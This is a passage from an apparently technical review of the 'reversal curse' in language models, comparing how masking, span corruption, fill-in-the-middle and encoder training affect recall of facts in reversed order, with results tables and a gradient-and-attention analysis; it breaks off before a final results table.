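These last results suggest that a pretrained model can learn to retrieve a name from practice at filling in parts of it, and that training need not hide the whole name. A 15% rate hides all of a four-token name about once in 2,000 passes. The model went through the 900 name-first documents ten times, with masking on half of the steps, so a whole name would have been hidden only two or three times across all 30 people. Yet the model could name most of them from their descriptions. Kitouni and colleagues trained their models from scratch, which may be why fixed-rate masking did so much worse in their tests.

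### Arithmetic and translation

Lv and colleagues also tested BICO on two practical tasks, where the gains were much smaller. They fine-tuned Llama 7B on GSM8K, a collection of arithmetic word problems, and tested it on reversed versions of such problems. An ordinary problem might give the number of packs of beef, the weight of each pack and the price per pound, and ask for the total cost. The reversed version gives the total cost and asks for the number of packs.

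BICO scored 6.53% on the reversed problems, compared with 5.33% for left-to-right training, and the two were almost equal on the original problems (38.28% and 38.21%). Lv and colleagues report that the gain on the reversed problems is statistically significant, but it is small in practice. The task also has little to do with the reversal curse, because the prompt contains everything the model needs. The hard part is working backwards from the total, not recalling a stored fact.

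The translation test is closer to the original problem. The model trained on 100 sentences that gave a Chinese phrase followed by its English equivalent, and then had to translate the same phrases from English into Chinese. It translated 51% of them correctly before this training, 63% after left-to-right training, and 69% after BICO. BICO's 6-point advantage over left-to-right training amounts to six phrases and could easily be chance. The 12-point gain from left-to-right training is surprising if the model learned nothing about the reverse direction, though it may only have learned what kind of answer the test required.

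### When the description comes first

Reversal fails almost completely when the training sentences put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The reverse query gives Hawthorne's name and asks for the description. After training with blank infilling or BICO, every model Lv and colleagues tested gave an exact match on fewer than 2% of these queries, although all answered at least 98% of the forward queries correctly.

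Strict scoring doesn't explain this. Scores on BLEU, which measures word overlap, were about 22 after blank infilling in GLM and 19 to 20 after left-to-right training. BICO raised the probability that Llama assigned to the correct description, but not enough to change the answers. Other ways of choosing words from the model's predictions made little difference.

Lv and colleagues suggest that "common sense" from pretraining interferes with giving a description from a name. A description such as "the American president" points to one person, but a name can lead to many descriptions. Asked who Joe Biden is, a model could correctly mention his age or interest in cars. On this view, the model can't determine which description is expected.

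This can't be the full explanation, because the same models did well at producing descriptions from names when the training sentences put the name first. After training with blank infilling or BICO, they gave the exact description 63% to 72% of the time, even though those names were just as open to other descriptions.

*Delving into the Reversal Curse* offers a different explanation, that models begin recalling a biographical fact from the person's name. It calls this a "thinking bias." The main evidence is a four-option multiple-choice test. After left-to-right training on name-first facts, models picked the right option 65% to 78% of the time, whether the question gave the name or the description. After the same training on description-first facts, they did about as well as random guessing.

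This failure is strange because the models had learned to get from description to name but didn't use that ability when given names to choose from. When a question gave the description and asked for a name without offering options, 85% to 94% of their answers included the correct name. When the same kind of question offered four names, their accuracy was 22% to 31%.

Other results in the paper are evidence of the bias. When the models had to write down a relevant fact before choosing an answer, they made a name the subject at least 70% of the time, for every model and type of question. One model had learned that Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies", but wrote that Xavier Pendleton composed it and chose Pendleton. In the middle and later layers of Llama 2, attention measurements showed more information flowing to the answer from names than from descriptions.

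The bias may come from ordinary text. In a sample of English Wikipedia sentences that mention a person by name, 76.9% had a name as the subject. The bias is also hard to remove. Training for 20 passes instead of 3 didn't help, and training on multiple-choice questions about other celebrities improved performance only on those celebrities.

A bias toward starting from names explains why the models don't use the link from description to name, but not why blank infilling fails to create a link from name to description. If anything, the bias should make that link easier to learn. BICO raised accuracy at producing names from descriptions to around 90%, but it hardly changed the multiple-choice results on description-first facts and lowered multiple-choice accuracy on name-first facts by 8 to 19 points. So the multiple-choice test and the reverse query seem to measure different things.

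The length of the missing text is another possible explanation, which neither paper tests directly. The descriptions average about 19 tokens. At a 15% masking rate, BICO would almost never hide a whole description, and fewer than one in a billion of GLM's standard blanks are that long. When only a few words of a description are missing, the model can use the rest of the description to predict them, so it has little need to learn anything from the name. The highest rate Lv and colleagues tried was 55%, and they tried it only on name-first facts. Even at that rate, masking would hide a whole 19-token description only about once in 86,000 passes.

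Uniform-rate masking hides far more of the text on some passes. About once in 120 passes, it hides a whole 19-token description but leaves at least part of a four-token name visible. This fits the better results of masked diffusion models on description-first facts, including the 37% exact-match score of the 1.1-billion-parameter model. Masked fine-tuning also does much better, with word-overlap scores of 83% to 100% in *Diffusion-Inspired Masked Fine-Tuning for Knowledge Injection in Autoregressive LLMs* (Pan, Hahami and colleagues, 2025). The lasting effects of pretraining therefore don't make these facts impossible to reverse.

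The evidence for the length explanation is indirect, and the results on names count against a simple version of it, since hiding parts of a name was enough there. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* controlled for length by inventing names of about 22 tokens, and the difference between name-first and description-first facts remained in the multiple-choice test. But that experiment used left-to-right training, so repeating it with BICO would be a better test. If length is the problem, names of 22 tokens should be nearly as hard to recover as descriptions.

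### Fill-in-the-middle

Many models learn to fill gaps without any change to their attention, through a method called fill-in-the-middle. *EFIM* (2025) describes splitting a training document into a beginning, a middle and an end, and moving the middle to the end of the input. The model still reads from left to right. The training data mixes these rearranged documents with ordinary ones. *Seed-Coder* (2025), for example, rearranged documents at a rate of 0.5 in the main stage of training a model for computer code, and 0.1 in a later stage.

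In principle, this gives the model practice in recalling the first name from the second, which left-to-right training lacks. If "Ann married Bob" is split so that the beginning is empty and the middle is "Ann", the model reads "married Bob" and then has to produce "Ann", the same order as in a reverse query.

The useful split may be rare in practice, because one cut has to fall before A and the other between A and B. If both cuts fall at random in a 1,000-token document, and the fact is halfway through with ten tokens between its two entities, the chance of a useful split is about 1%, or half that if the method rearranges only half of the documents. The chance is even lower for facts near the start of a document.

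No one appears to have published a test of whether fill-in-the-middle training helps a model answer reverse queries. The closest evidence comes from *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, which compared matched Llama 3.2 models trained with and without the method on text that included repeated book excerpts. Given the start of an excerpt, the fill-in-the-middle models more often recovered short or partly matching passages, while the left-to-right models more often gave high confidence to long exact continuations. Even with the fill-in-the-middle format, word-for-word recall depended mainly on the text before the gap, and the text after it was not enough by itself. This is discouraging for reversal, though reciting a passage from a book is a different task from naming one entity given another.

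### T5 and span corruption

T5 learns by span corruption, an objective close to GLM's. Training replaces several runs of tokens with numbered markers. An encoder reads the corrupted text in both directions, and a separate decoder writes out the missing runs, always from left to right. GLM uses a single network for both jobs and varies the order of the runs.

There also seems to be no direct test of span corruption on reversed facts. The T5 model's zero score on reverse queries about the invented celebrities doesn't settle the question. T5 was pretrained with span corruption, but GLM's zeros show that this kind of pretraining doesn't prevent reversal failures when a model learns the facts themselves in another way.

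There is better evidence on how well T5 learns facts in general. In *Bidirectional LMs are Better Knowledge Memorizers?*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on 12,290 facts from Wikipedia's "Did you know" section. Flan-T5, a version of T5 with 770 million parameters, answered 46.09% of the basic recall questions correctly after learning the facts by span corruption. Llama-3.1, with 8 billion parameters, answered 1.49% correctly after next-token training and 16.09% after training to predict missing spans from a damaged copy of the text in its prompt.

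These questions don't separate forward recall from reverse recall. For example, one fact is that Kanye West first wrote the chorus of "Gold Digger" from a female point of view. The question asks for the song and mentions both West, who comes before the title in the original sentence, and the female point of view, which comes after it.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that T5's advantage may come from its architecture, since Llama did worse even with a similar objective. But T5 was pretrained to fill in missing spans and Llama was not. The researchers also updated all of T5's weights, but trained only a small set of added weights in the larger Llama models. A fairer test would fine-tune one copy of T5 by span corruption and another by next-token prediction, both on facts stated in a single order, as Lv and colleagues did with GLM.

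## Whether BERT-style encoders generalize symmetric facts

BERT-style encoders can learn to complete a symmetric fact in an order that never appeared in their training data, but in the experiment that showed this, BERT also reversed relations that don't hold both ways. Published results on how well these encoders handle reversal seem to conflict, mostly because the models were tested on different tasks. One group reports 99% accuracy on reversed facts, while another reports that encoders often fail even on forward queries.

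### Learning symmetry from invented facts

Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020) ran the earliest of these tests in *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, three years before the reversal curse was named. They tested whether BERT could infer facts missing from its training data. They trained it from scratch on invented facts, so they knew exactly what was in that data. Each fact linked two entities by a relation, as in "Barack married Michelle", but with meaningless strings in place of the words.

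The vocabulary had 5,000 entities and 500 relations. Half of the relations were symmetric, and the other half linked entities at random. The researchers generated each symmetric fact in both orders, then held out the reversed versions of 10% of these facts for testing. If BERT had trained on "A r B" for a symmetric relation r, the test gave it "B r □" and the right answer was A. The test is mixed because BERT saw most of the symmetric facts in both orders.

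BERT completed the missing facts with 98.40% precision. On a separate corpus of inverse relations, such as "John loves soccer" and "soccer thrills John", its precision was 87.21%. The researchers didn't train a left-to-right model on the same data, but such models have scored close to zero in later mixed tests.

The high scores were limited to inferences from a single fact. BERT's precision was 0.01% when it had to combine two facts, such as inferring that leopards are faster than snails because leopards are faster than sheep and sheep are faster than snails.

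The conditions were also easy for fixed-rate masking, because every entity was a single token.

### Treating every relation as symmetric

Kassner and colleagues then queried BERT in the same way about the 250 random relations. After training on "A r B", it completed "B r □" with A close to 100% of the time, apparently because it had learned that every relation is symmetric.

BERT reversed these relations without evidence that they were reversible. Most mixed tests don't check for this kind of over-reversal.

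The researchers consider this test unfair to BERT, since the training data contained no direct evidence that any relation was not symmetric. The only clue was indirect: facts with symmetric relations mostly came in reversed pairs, and the random facts didn't. But BERT also had to answer a query with no known answer, and A was a reasonable guess because the data at least connected it to B through that relation.

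They therefore added relations with clear evidence against symmetry. For each fact "A r B", the new data also included "B r C", with C different from A. BERT memorized the training facts perfectly, but it treated only 14.85% of the held-out facts as non-symmetric and the rest as symmetric, even though the training data included no reversed facts for these relations.

The 14.85% is presumably the share of cases in which BERT avoided answering A. BERT could not have named C that often, because C was random and nothing else in the data pointed to it. If so, a model that had learned which relations were symmetric would have scored close to 100%.

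The inverse relations had a similar problem. A model that has learned "John loves soccer" should infer "soccer thrills John". BERT could do this, but it also tended to produce the equivalents of "John thrills soccer" and "soccer loves John". When the researchers added facts to show that neither relation was symmetric, precision on the correct inverse fell from 87.21% to 17%. However, the added facts, as written in the paper, would give each test query a second true answer, which could lower the score for an unrelated reason. This may just be a notation error, since the added facts for the symmetric corpus don't have this problem.

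BERT seems to have ignored the order of entities and relations mainly when it had to go beyond the facts it was trained on. It must have used order for facts in the form it had seen in training, because it completed these perfectly even when B had A on one side and C on the other. So learning which entities and relations belong together, without their order, can't entirely explain the results.

Kassner and colleagues note that most English verbs are not symmetric, so people probably assume that a new relation holds in only one direction without evidence otherwise. BERT seemed to treat new relations as symmetric by default. But half of the relations in its first corpus were symmetric, far more than in English, and the corpus used meaningless strings instead of words like "married" and "likes", whose meanings could have helped distinguish symmetric relations from others. The researchers also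 caution that the result may not hold for much larger datasets with millions of examples of each relation.

Masking does not always cause over-reversal. In the three-entity task of Kitouni and colleagues, a model trained with uniform-rate masking avoided it after training on questions in both directions.

### Symmetry in encoders trained on ordinary text

Kassner and colleagues also tested two encoders trained on ordinary text, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large. RoBERTa is a later model that uses the same kind of masking. For each relation, they checked whether a model's answers in the two directions were consistent with each other, and reported the results of whichever model was more consistent:

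| Relation | Consistent | Consistent and correct | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares borders with | 152 | 152 | 2 |
| Is the capital of / 's capital is | 59 | 59 | 1 |
| Is the opposite of | 179 | 170 | 71 |
| Is smaller/larger than (countries) | 54 | 23 | 99 |
| Is smaller/larger than (planets) | 9 | 9 | 36 |

The near-perfect results for borders and capitals are weak evidence of reversal, because both versions of these facts are common in ordinary text and a model could have memorized both. A web search by the researchers found 54,800 results for "Jakarta is the capital of Indonesia" and 1,290 for "Indonesia's capital is Jakarta".

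The results for opposites are also less impressive than they look, because the models gave many of the same words when the prompt was "is the same as". For example, they completed that prompt with "low" for high and "high" for low. The models had evidently learned to associate such words, but they didn't reliably distinguish being opposite from being the same.

For sizes, the models only had to choose between two words, as in "Jupiter is □ than Mercury". Random choices would be consistent half the time. The models were consistent 35% of the time for countries and 20% for planets, so they usually chose the same word in both directions. One model's answers implied both that Brazil is smaller than Russia and that Russia is smaller than Brazil. The pattern looks like over-reversal in ordinary English, although a general preference for one of the two words would also produce it.

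Mruthyunjaya, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Language Models as Symbolic Knowledge Graphs*, tested more relations, using facts from Wikidata. For symmetric relations such as "is a sibling of", they took the pairs for which a model got at least one direction right and measured how often it got both right. For inverse relations, they did the same with the two differently named relations. These are the percentages when only a model's first answer counts:

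| Model | Symmetric relations | Inverse relations |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 11.86 | 18.06 |
| RoBERTa-base | 8.51 | 12.50 |
| GPT-3 | 7.33 | 14.66 |
| GPT-4 | 38.19 | 15.34 |

BERT did better than the far larger GPT-3 on both kinds of relation. But GPT-4 did much better than BERT on symmetric relations, so the results don't show a consistent advantage for encoders. The scoring also differed between models. BERT received one mask per answer token, which revealed the answer's length, and it could get partial credit. The score ignores pairs that a model got wrong in both directions, so a weak model's score may rest on very few pairs.

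The same benchmark also tests non-symmetric relations, on which BERT scored 7.00%. A model earns credit only if it gets the original fact right and doesn't make the false reversal, so a model that got every original fact wrong but never made a false reversal would score zero. We therefore can't infer from the 7.00% how often BERT made false reversals.

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models* (2024), Cao, Yamada and colleagues tested people and language models on opposites and synonyms. They gave one word of a pair and asked for the other, then swapped the two. A pair counted only if the right word was among the first five answers both times. On a scale from 0 to 1, people scored 0.88 for opposites and 0.65 for synonyms. The best model, the left-to-right Llama-3 with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.67 and 0.34.

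The encoders did well for their size on synonyms. BERT-large scored 0.28 and RoBERTa-large 0.27, while Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters scored 0.21. Left-to-right models generally did better on opposites. The score doesn't distinguish a model that doesn't know a word's synonym from one that knows it in only one direction, because both fail.

In all of these tests, the models may have seen both orders of a fact in training, so the scores show how consistently a model uses a symmetric relation but not whether it inferred one direction from the other.

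### The claim that BERT escapes the reversal curse

Wu, Yang and Wang (2023) conclude in *Exploring the Reversal Curse and Other Deductive Logical Reasoning* that BERT is immune to the reversal curse. After they fine-tuned BERT-base on Berglund and colleagues' facts about invented celebrities, it scored about 99% on the reversed facts, while GPT-3 scored close to zero.

But BERT had an easier task. GPT-3 had to produce the missing name or description, whereas BERT read a complete sentence and labelled it true or false. Guessing would get half right. BERT also didn't have to recall one entity from the other, because the sentence contained both. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, even left-to-right models did much better on reversed name-first facts when they could choose from a list. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison with GPT-3 isn't entirely fair, but they didn't make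 it fairer by training a left-to-right model as a classifier.

A more serious problem is that true sentences used only the original names and false ones only invented names. To make the false training sentences, they replaced the original names with 30 invented ones in half of the 900 description-first sentences. The false test sentences used the same invented names. For example, a true sentence might name Uriah Hawthorne as the composer of "Abyssal Melodies", and the false one Landon Everwood.

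A model could therefore get every answer right by memorizing which names were in which group, without learning who composed what. This would work even with the sentence reversed, because the name would still be there. A better test would have paired Hawthorne with another celebrity's description, so that the model could not answer from the names alone. Without this control, the 99% score is not evidence that BERT can reverse a fact.

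Another experiment by Wu and colleagues suggests that BERT takes this kind of shortcut. They trained it to judge sentences about two groups of friends, such as whether a list of two people's mutual friends was correct, and it was 99% accurate. They then tested it on sentences about three groups, half of them true and half false.

BERT's precision (the share of sentences it labelled true that were true) was 93% to 100% when the false sentences contained names from outside the three groups, but only 50% to 56% when they used only names from the groups. In one test on superhero names, BERT accepted all 50 true sentences and about 43 of the 50 false ones (calculated from the reported precision). The researchers concluded that it relied on repeated words rather than the logic of the sentence.

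That experiment used sets of friends, so it doesn't prove that BERT took a shortcut with the celebrities. But the shortcut was even easier in the celebrities' case, because BERT had already seen the new names labelled as false during training. Wu and colleagues' own results therefore remove most of the support for their claim about the reversal curse, though they don't show that BERT has the curse.

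### Failure on forward queries

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, reached a much more negative conclusion about encoders. They invented biographies of 100,000 people. Each biography began with the person's name and used six sentences to give their birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. The test questions, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", also ran forward from name to attribute, so they didn't test reversal.

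To make a fair comparison, the researchers built an encoder from their left-to-right model, a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. They kept the tokenizer and positional encoding but let every token attend to every other. They called this model GBERT and trained it with BERT's usual masking, except that they masked whole words. They trained GBERT for almost twice as many steps as the left-to-right model.

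Both models also trained on questions and answers about half of the people, and the test used questions about the other half. For GBERT, each question ended with as many masks as the answer had tokens, which made the task easier by revealing the answer's length. The model had to fill in every mask correctly.

On the simplest version of the biographies, the left-to-right model answered 86.6% of the questions correctly when it learned biographies and questions together. GBERT did well on birth dates and majors but poorly on the other four kinds of fact. Adding differently worded versions of each biography didn't fix this, though it greatly helped the left-to-right model when it learned the questions after the biographies.

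Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation is that masking teaches an encoder to predict a word from the visible words most closely related to it. If training hides "Bellevue" in "Bellevue, WA", the state is a strong clue to the city. With a 15% masking rate, the state remains visible 85% of the time, so the model learns to connect the city with the state and has less need to connect either of them with the person. That clue is missing when a question hides the whole answer, including the state.

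Birth dates are different because the month, day and year are independent. Knowing that someone was born on October 2 doesn't help the model predict the year, so it has to use the person's name. Many majors are a single word, so the model has no other part of the answer to rely on.

The researchers found further support for this by probing GBERT. They froze the network except for a small adjustment at the input, gave it only a person's name, and trained a simple classifier to predict the person's details from its output. The classifier succeeded on much the same kinds of fact as GBERT itself, which suggests that GBERT had not stored the other facts in a form retrievable from the name alone.

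This changes the usual account of why BERT has difficulty with long answers. GBERT could recall birth dates even though they have several words. The difficulty depends on whether one part of the answer reveals another, as well as on how many parts there are. The same effect may have contributed to the failure of fixed-rate masking at 40% in Kitouni and colleagues' lookup task, where one visible token of a key could identify the rest. It doesn't explain the failure at 85% well, because at that rate the rest of the key was usually hidden too.

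### What Allen-Zhu and Li tested in reverse

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in a companion part of *Physics of Language Models*, also tested reverse queries, which they call inverse search. They tested only left-to-right models (GPT-2, Llama and Mistral). Accuracy was close to zero, even when the question gave all six facts about a person and asked only for their first name. It improved when the biographies put some of the facts before the name.

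The paper says that BERT can't solve this problem because it has even more trouble with forward queries. This is an inference from the GBERT results, since the paper doesn't report asking GBERT to name a person from their details. The paper's explanation for GBERT's forward failures doesn't establish how GBERT would have answered such questions.

First, middle and last names were independent in this dataset, which might make them easy to recall, like the parts of a date. But there were 400,000 possible combinations of middle and last name for only 100,000 people, so about 78% of people would have a combination that nobody else had. A model could therefore memorize which first name went with each of these combinations without using the rest of the biography.

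GBERT's masking hid whole words, so asking it only for the first name would have been an informative test. The pessimistic prediction may still be right for full names, since fixed-rate masking did badly in both directions in Kitouni and colleagues' biography test.

### Why the results differ

The main tests of encoders differ in several ways that affect how their scores should be read:

| Test | Task | Answer | Other facts in both orders | Measured over-reversal |
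|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kassner and colleagues | Reverse query | One token | Yes | Yes |
| Wu and colleagues | True or false | A label | No | No |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Forward query | One or more words | No | No |
| Coda-Forno and colleagues | Reverse query | Sometimes several tokens | Yes | No |

The 98.40% that Kassner and colleagues report is compatible with GBERT's failures because the tests hid answers differently. In the first test, hiding one token hid the whole answer, so BERT had to use the other entity or the relation. In the second, the answer was only partly hidden, and the visible part was often a better clue than the person's name. Neither result shows whether an encoder that has never seen reversed facts would answer reverse queries.

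Training on other facts in both orders could be particularly important for BERT. Jeon and colleagues point out that BERT adds position information to each token's representation, so the evidence that B provides for A can depend on where B appears. This training could teach BERT to use B in either position, and in Kassner and colleagues' experiment it apparently did so for every relation.

Encoders can sometimes answer reverse queries correctly even when the answers are longer. BERT-Large scored 60.2% and 86.4% on reverse queries in two mixed tests by Coda-Forno and colleagues, one of which used the invented celebrities, whose names span several tokens. Unlike GBERT and the BERT of Kassner and colleagues, BERT-Large had already been pretrained on a large amount of ordinary text, but the tests differ in too many other ways to attribute the difference in results to pretraining.

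Those experiments are from 2026, but they used BERT-Large, a 2018 model, and there seems to be no comparable test of a newer encoder. They also don't rule out the problem that Kassner and colleagues found. The 60.2% comes from comparisons between invented creatures, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", with 28 different comparison words. A model could get the reversed question right just by learning to name "femp" whenever it saw "glon". To check for this, researchers would also need to ask what glon are *more* dangerous than and measure how often the model still answered "femp".

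## How training on hidden tokens carries over to the reversed sentence

Hiding "Ann" in "Ann married Bob" teaches a model to fill a blank before "Bob", but the reverse query "Bob married □" puts the blank after "Bob". Nothing in the training objective connects the two sentences, so a model could learn the first task perfectly and still fail the second. Yet masked diffusion models answer many reverse queries after fine-tuning on facts in a single order, so some of what they learn must carry over to the new position.

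Jeon and colleagues attribute this to how transformers store associations between tokens. In their account, "Bob" provides the same evidence for "Ann" wherever it appears in the sentence, and attention determines how much of that evidence reaches the blank. Coda-Forno and colleagues examined trained models and concluded that a model stores the two directions of a fact separately. The two results are compatible, although they seem opposed, because the two papers compare different pairs of predictions.

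### The same evidence on either side of the blank

Jeon and colleagues analyse a one-layer transformer with bidirectional attention. At the blank, the model gives every possible answer a score, and a higher score means a higher probability. The score for Ann is

$$z_{\text{Ann}}=\sum_{k}\alpha_k\,Y_{\text{Ann},\,x_k},$$

where $x_k$ is the token at position $k$ and $\alpha_k$ is the share of the blank's attention that goes to that position. $Y$ is a table of learned numbers with a row for each possible answer and a column for each possible input token. (The proof by Zhu, Huang and colleagues about left-to-right training uses a similar table with the rows and columns swapped.)

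Bob's contribution to Ann's score is therefore $\alpha_{\text{Bob}}\,Y_{\text{Ann},\text{Bob}}$. The second factor measures how strongly Bob suggests Ann and does not depend on Bob's position, so moving Bob from the right of the blank to the left changes only the first. Jeon and colleagues call the table "storage" and the attention "routing".

This separation depends on how the model represents position. A transformer computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token. Comparing the query at one position with the key at another determines how strongly the first attends to the second, and the value vector is the content that attention passes on. In many recent models, including Llama, position affects only the comparison of queries and keys. BERT instead adds a position vector to each token's representation at the input, so a token's value vector also depends on its position.

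### What one training step does to the reverse query

Suppose there are only four candidates for the blank in "□ married Bob", the model considers them equally likely, and half of the blank's attention goes to Bob. If the right answer is Ann, a training step changes Bob's column of the table as follows:

$$\Delta Y_{\text{Ann},\text{Bob}}=\eta\,\alpha\,(1-p_{\text{Ann}}),\qquad \Delta Y_{C,\text{Bob}}=-\eta\,\alpha\,p_C,$$

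where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $p$ is the model's current probability and $C$ is any of the other three women. With a learning rate of 1, Ann's entry rises by 0.375 and the other three fall by 0.125 each.

The reverse query uses the same column. If the blank in "Bob married □" also puts half its attention on Bob, and only Bob's column has changed, Ann's probability rises from 25% to 30%. If it puts only a tenth of its attention on Bob, her probability rises to 26%.

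Jeon and colleagues prove that the effect always has this sign in their model. Let $L_{\text{train}}$ be the loss on the training sentence with Ann hidden and $L_{\text{rev}}$ the loss on the reverse query. Their gradients with respect to Bob's column have a positive inner product:

$$\langle\nabla L_{\text{train}},\nabla L_{\text{rev}}\rangle=\alpha\,\alpha'\Big[(1-p_{\text{Ann}})(1-p'_{\text{Ann}})+\sum_{C\neq\text{Ann}}p_C\,p'_C\Big]>0.$$

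Symbols with a prime belong to the reverse query, and the others to the training sentence. "To first order" means that a small training step lowers the reverse loss by about $\eta$ times this quantity, with an error that shrinks as the square of the step size. In the example with half the attention on Bob, the predicted drop in the reverse loss is 0.19, and the exact drop is 0.18.

The quantity approaches zero once the model is nearly certain of Ann in the training sentence. The theorem therefore shows that the reverse query improves along with the training sentence, but not by how much. It covers only Bob's column, while a real training step also changes the attention weights.

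Under stronger assumptions, the probability of Ann approaches 1 in both sentences. The assumptions are that Bob is the only informative token in both sentences and that the blank in the reverse query keeps attending to Bob. Jeon and colleagues warn against expecting this result in practical models, where other words draw attention away from Bob and add other evidence.

Left-to-right training has no such effect, because the model never predicts Ann from a context that contains Bob. In the same one-layer setting, it raises $Y_{\text{Bob},\text{Ann}}$ but doesn't change Bob's column, which agrees with the earlier proof by Zhu, Huang and colleagues. Calderon and colleagues' view that reversal failures are failures of recall therefore can't extend to facts this model has seen in only one order, because Bob's column contains nothing to recall.

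### Whether attention still finds Bob

The stored evidence helps only if the model attends to Bob when it fills in the blank in the reverse query. Jeon and colleagues examine whether it does so under two ways of encoding position.

ALiBi adds a number to each attention score that depends only on the distance between the two tokens. If Bob stands $\Delta_1$ places to the right of the blank in training and $\Delta_2$ places to its left in the reverse query, the two scores are

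$$S_{\text{train}}=q\cdot k+b\Delta_1,\qquad S_{\text{rev}}=q\cdot k-b\Delta_2,$$

where $q$ is the blank's query vector, $k$ is Bob's key vector and $b$ is a fixed slope. The part that depends on Bob is identical. The scores are therefore perfectly correlated across names, and a name that attracts attention on one side of the blank also attracts it on the other.

Rotary position embedding (RoPE), the method used by Llama, gives a weaker guarantee. It splits each vector into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the distance, with a different speed for each pair. When Bob moves from $\Delta$ places right of the blank to $\Delta$ places left, the slow pairs hardly change, but the fast ones may end up pointing in any direction. Under certain assumptions, the expected correlation between the two scores is at least

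$$\frac{2}{D}\sum_{s=1}^{D/2}\cos(2\theta_s\Delta),$$

where $D$ is the number of dimensions and $\theta_s$ is the rotation speed of pair $s$. For distances up to 50 tokens, this bound never falls below 0.34 with 64 dimensions, or 0.41 with 256. When the two distances differ, there is no such simple formula, but simulations with distances up to 30 tokens gave positive bounds throughout, the lowest being 0.22.

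The proof's assumptions are fairly restrictive. It treats the blank's query vector as random and requires that, within each pair, Bob's key vector vary at least as much along the query's direction as across it. Jeon and colleagues checked the second condition in nine trained one-layer models and found that it held for only 55% to 57% of pairs, barely more than half. They also prove a more general version, which requires only that a weighted sum over all the pairs be positive, but their measurements don't establish that trained models satisfy it. The theorem makes it plausible that attention finds Bob on either side, but the evidence that it does comes from experiments.

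### Tests with one layer

For these experiments, Jeon and colleagues used pairs of letters such as "d" and "D", with zeros filling the rest of the sequence. The lowercase letter always came first in training, so no pair ever appeared in reverse. With three positions, for example, the training data included "dD0", "d0D" and "0dD", but never "Dd0". The model then had to recover the lowercase letter from the capital in both orders.

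They trained a one-layer masked diffusion model with RoPE and a one-layer left-to-right model in the style of GPT-2. Accuracies are in percent:

| Sequence length | Masked diffusion, trained order | Masked diffusion, reversed | Left-to-right, trained order | Left-to-right, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.3 | 43.1 | 99.8 | 0 |
| 20 | 97.4 | 55.7 | 99.8 | 0 |
| 30 | 96.9 | 33.9 | 99.9 | 0 |
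| 40 | 97.3 | 38.4 | 99.9 | 0 |

The averages cover three training runs, except that Jeon and colleagues left out one run at length 20 that never learned the trained order.

The masked model clearly transfers something to the reversed order, but it gets about half or more of the reversed queries wrong. At lengths 10, 20 and 30, the capital letter received more attention than any other position in every reverse query. Its median share was 59%, 83% and 57%, when an even split would have given it 10% or less. Since the model attends most to the correct position, the errors must come from its attention to other positions, where the zeros and the blank itself can add evidence for a wrong letter, or from parts of the network that the formula leaves out. Reverse accuracy was highest at length 20, where the capital received the most attention, and lowest at length 30, where it received the least,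 but three lengths are too few to establish a pattern.

Jeon and colleagues also compared the gradients of the two losses over all the model's weights, not just the column in the theorem. The gradients pointed in broadly the same direction throughout training, so the attention weights did not cancel the benefit of the shared table.

### Changing how the model represents position

If the account is right, reverse accuracy should depend on the positional encoding even when the objective stays the same. Jeon and colleagues retrained the one-layer masked model with three encodings and kept the data, size and training procedure fixed. These are the accuracies on reversed queries, in percent:

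| Sequence length | Learned absolute | RoPE | ALiBi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.5 | 43.1 | 99.8 |
| 20 | 27.8 | 55.7 | 99.5 |

All of the models scored at least 97% in the trained order. At length 10, scores differed by almost 90 points even though the masking objective was the same. This is the clearest evidence that hiding A is only part of what makes reversal work.

The comparison between RoPE and ALiBi is more informative because neither encoding puts position into the value vectors. They differ only in how position affects attention, so the gap between their scores supports the claims about routing. Learned absolute positions affect both the value vectors and attention, so their low scores fit the theory but don't show how much of the damage comes from storage and how much from attention.

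ALiBi's near-perfect score could also mean that the model ignores token order. The test sequences contain no relation, and every reversal counts as correct, so a model that ignored order would score just as well. Such a model would also over-reverse, meaning it would reverse relations that hold in only one direction. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover over-reversal and that ALiBi may be worse at tasks in which order matters.

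### The same signs in large models

LLaDA has many layers, so the theorems don't apply to it directly. Jeon and colleagues therefore looked for the effects the theory predicts while fine-tuning it on parent-child facts stated in only one order. For a training sentence such as "Alice's child is Bob", they compared the blank in "□'s child is Bob" with the one in "Bob's parent is □".

Attention scores for Bob were positively correlated between the two sentences at every distance tested, and the gradients of the two losses were aligned. The probability of the correct answer to the reverse query rose steadily, though it stayed below the probability in the training sentence. Dream, the diffusion model converted from a left-to-right one, showed the same effects, but they were weaker and less regular.

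These measurements are consistent with the theory, but the gradients would align to some extent even if Bob played no part, because both sentences have the answer "Alice" and training makes the model more likely to output it. A useful control would be a question with the same answer about someone who isn't Alice's child. The increase in probability could also partly reflect a general tendency to output "Alice". LLaDA's exact-match score of nearly 50% on reversed queries is better evidence that it uses Bob to find Alice.

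The theory explains only recall, not how a model knows that "child" and "parent" are inverses, which is a separate ability in the experiments of Zhu, Liu and colleagues. The theory is therefore compatible with *DiffER*'s claim that a lack of examples of inverse relations causes some of the failures.

### Which tokens the model has to predict

Coda-Forno and colleagues started with objectives known to help with reversal and removed parts of the training signal until the objectives no longer helped. All their tests were mixed.

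The experiments used four sets of invented facts. Simple Reversal contains three-token facts. Nonsense Entities contains 100 comparisons between made-up entities, such as "femp" and "glon", and 40% of its training sentences also appear in reverse. The third set describes invented celebrities. The fourth, Semantic Structure, describes a hierarchy of 110 categories in made-up words, such as "gruds" for dogs and "abmes" for mammals.

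On Simple Reversal, the researchers trained small models from scratch. On the other sets, they fine-tuned BERT-Large by ordinary masking and Gemma 3 4B by masked fine-tuning, in which the model reads a masked copy of the text and then writes out the full version. Reverse accuracies are in percent:

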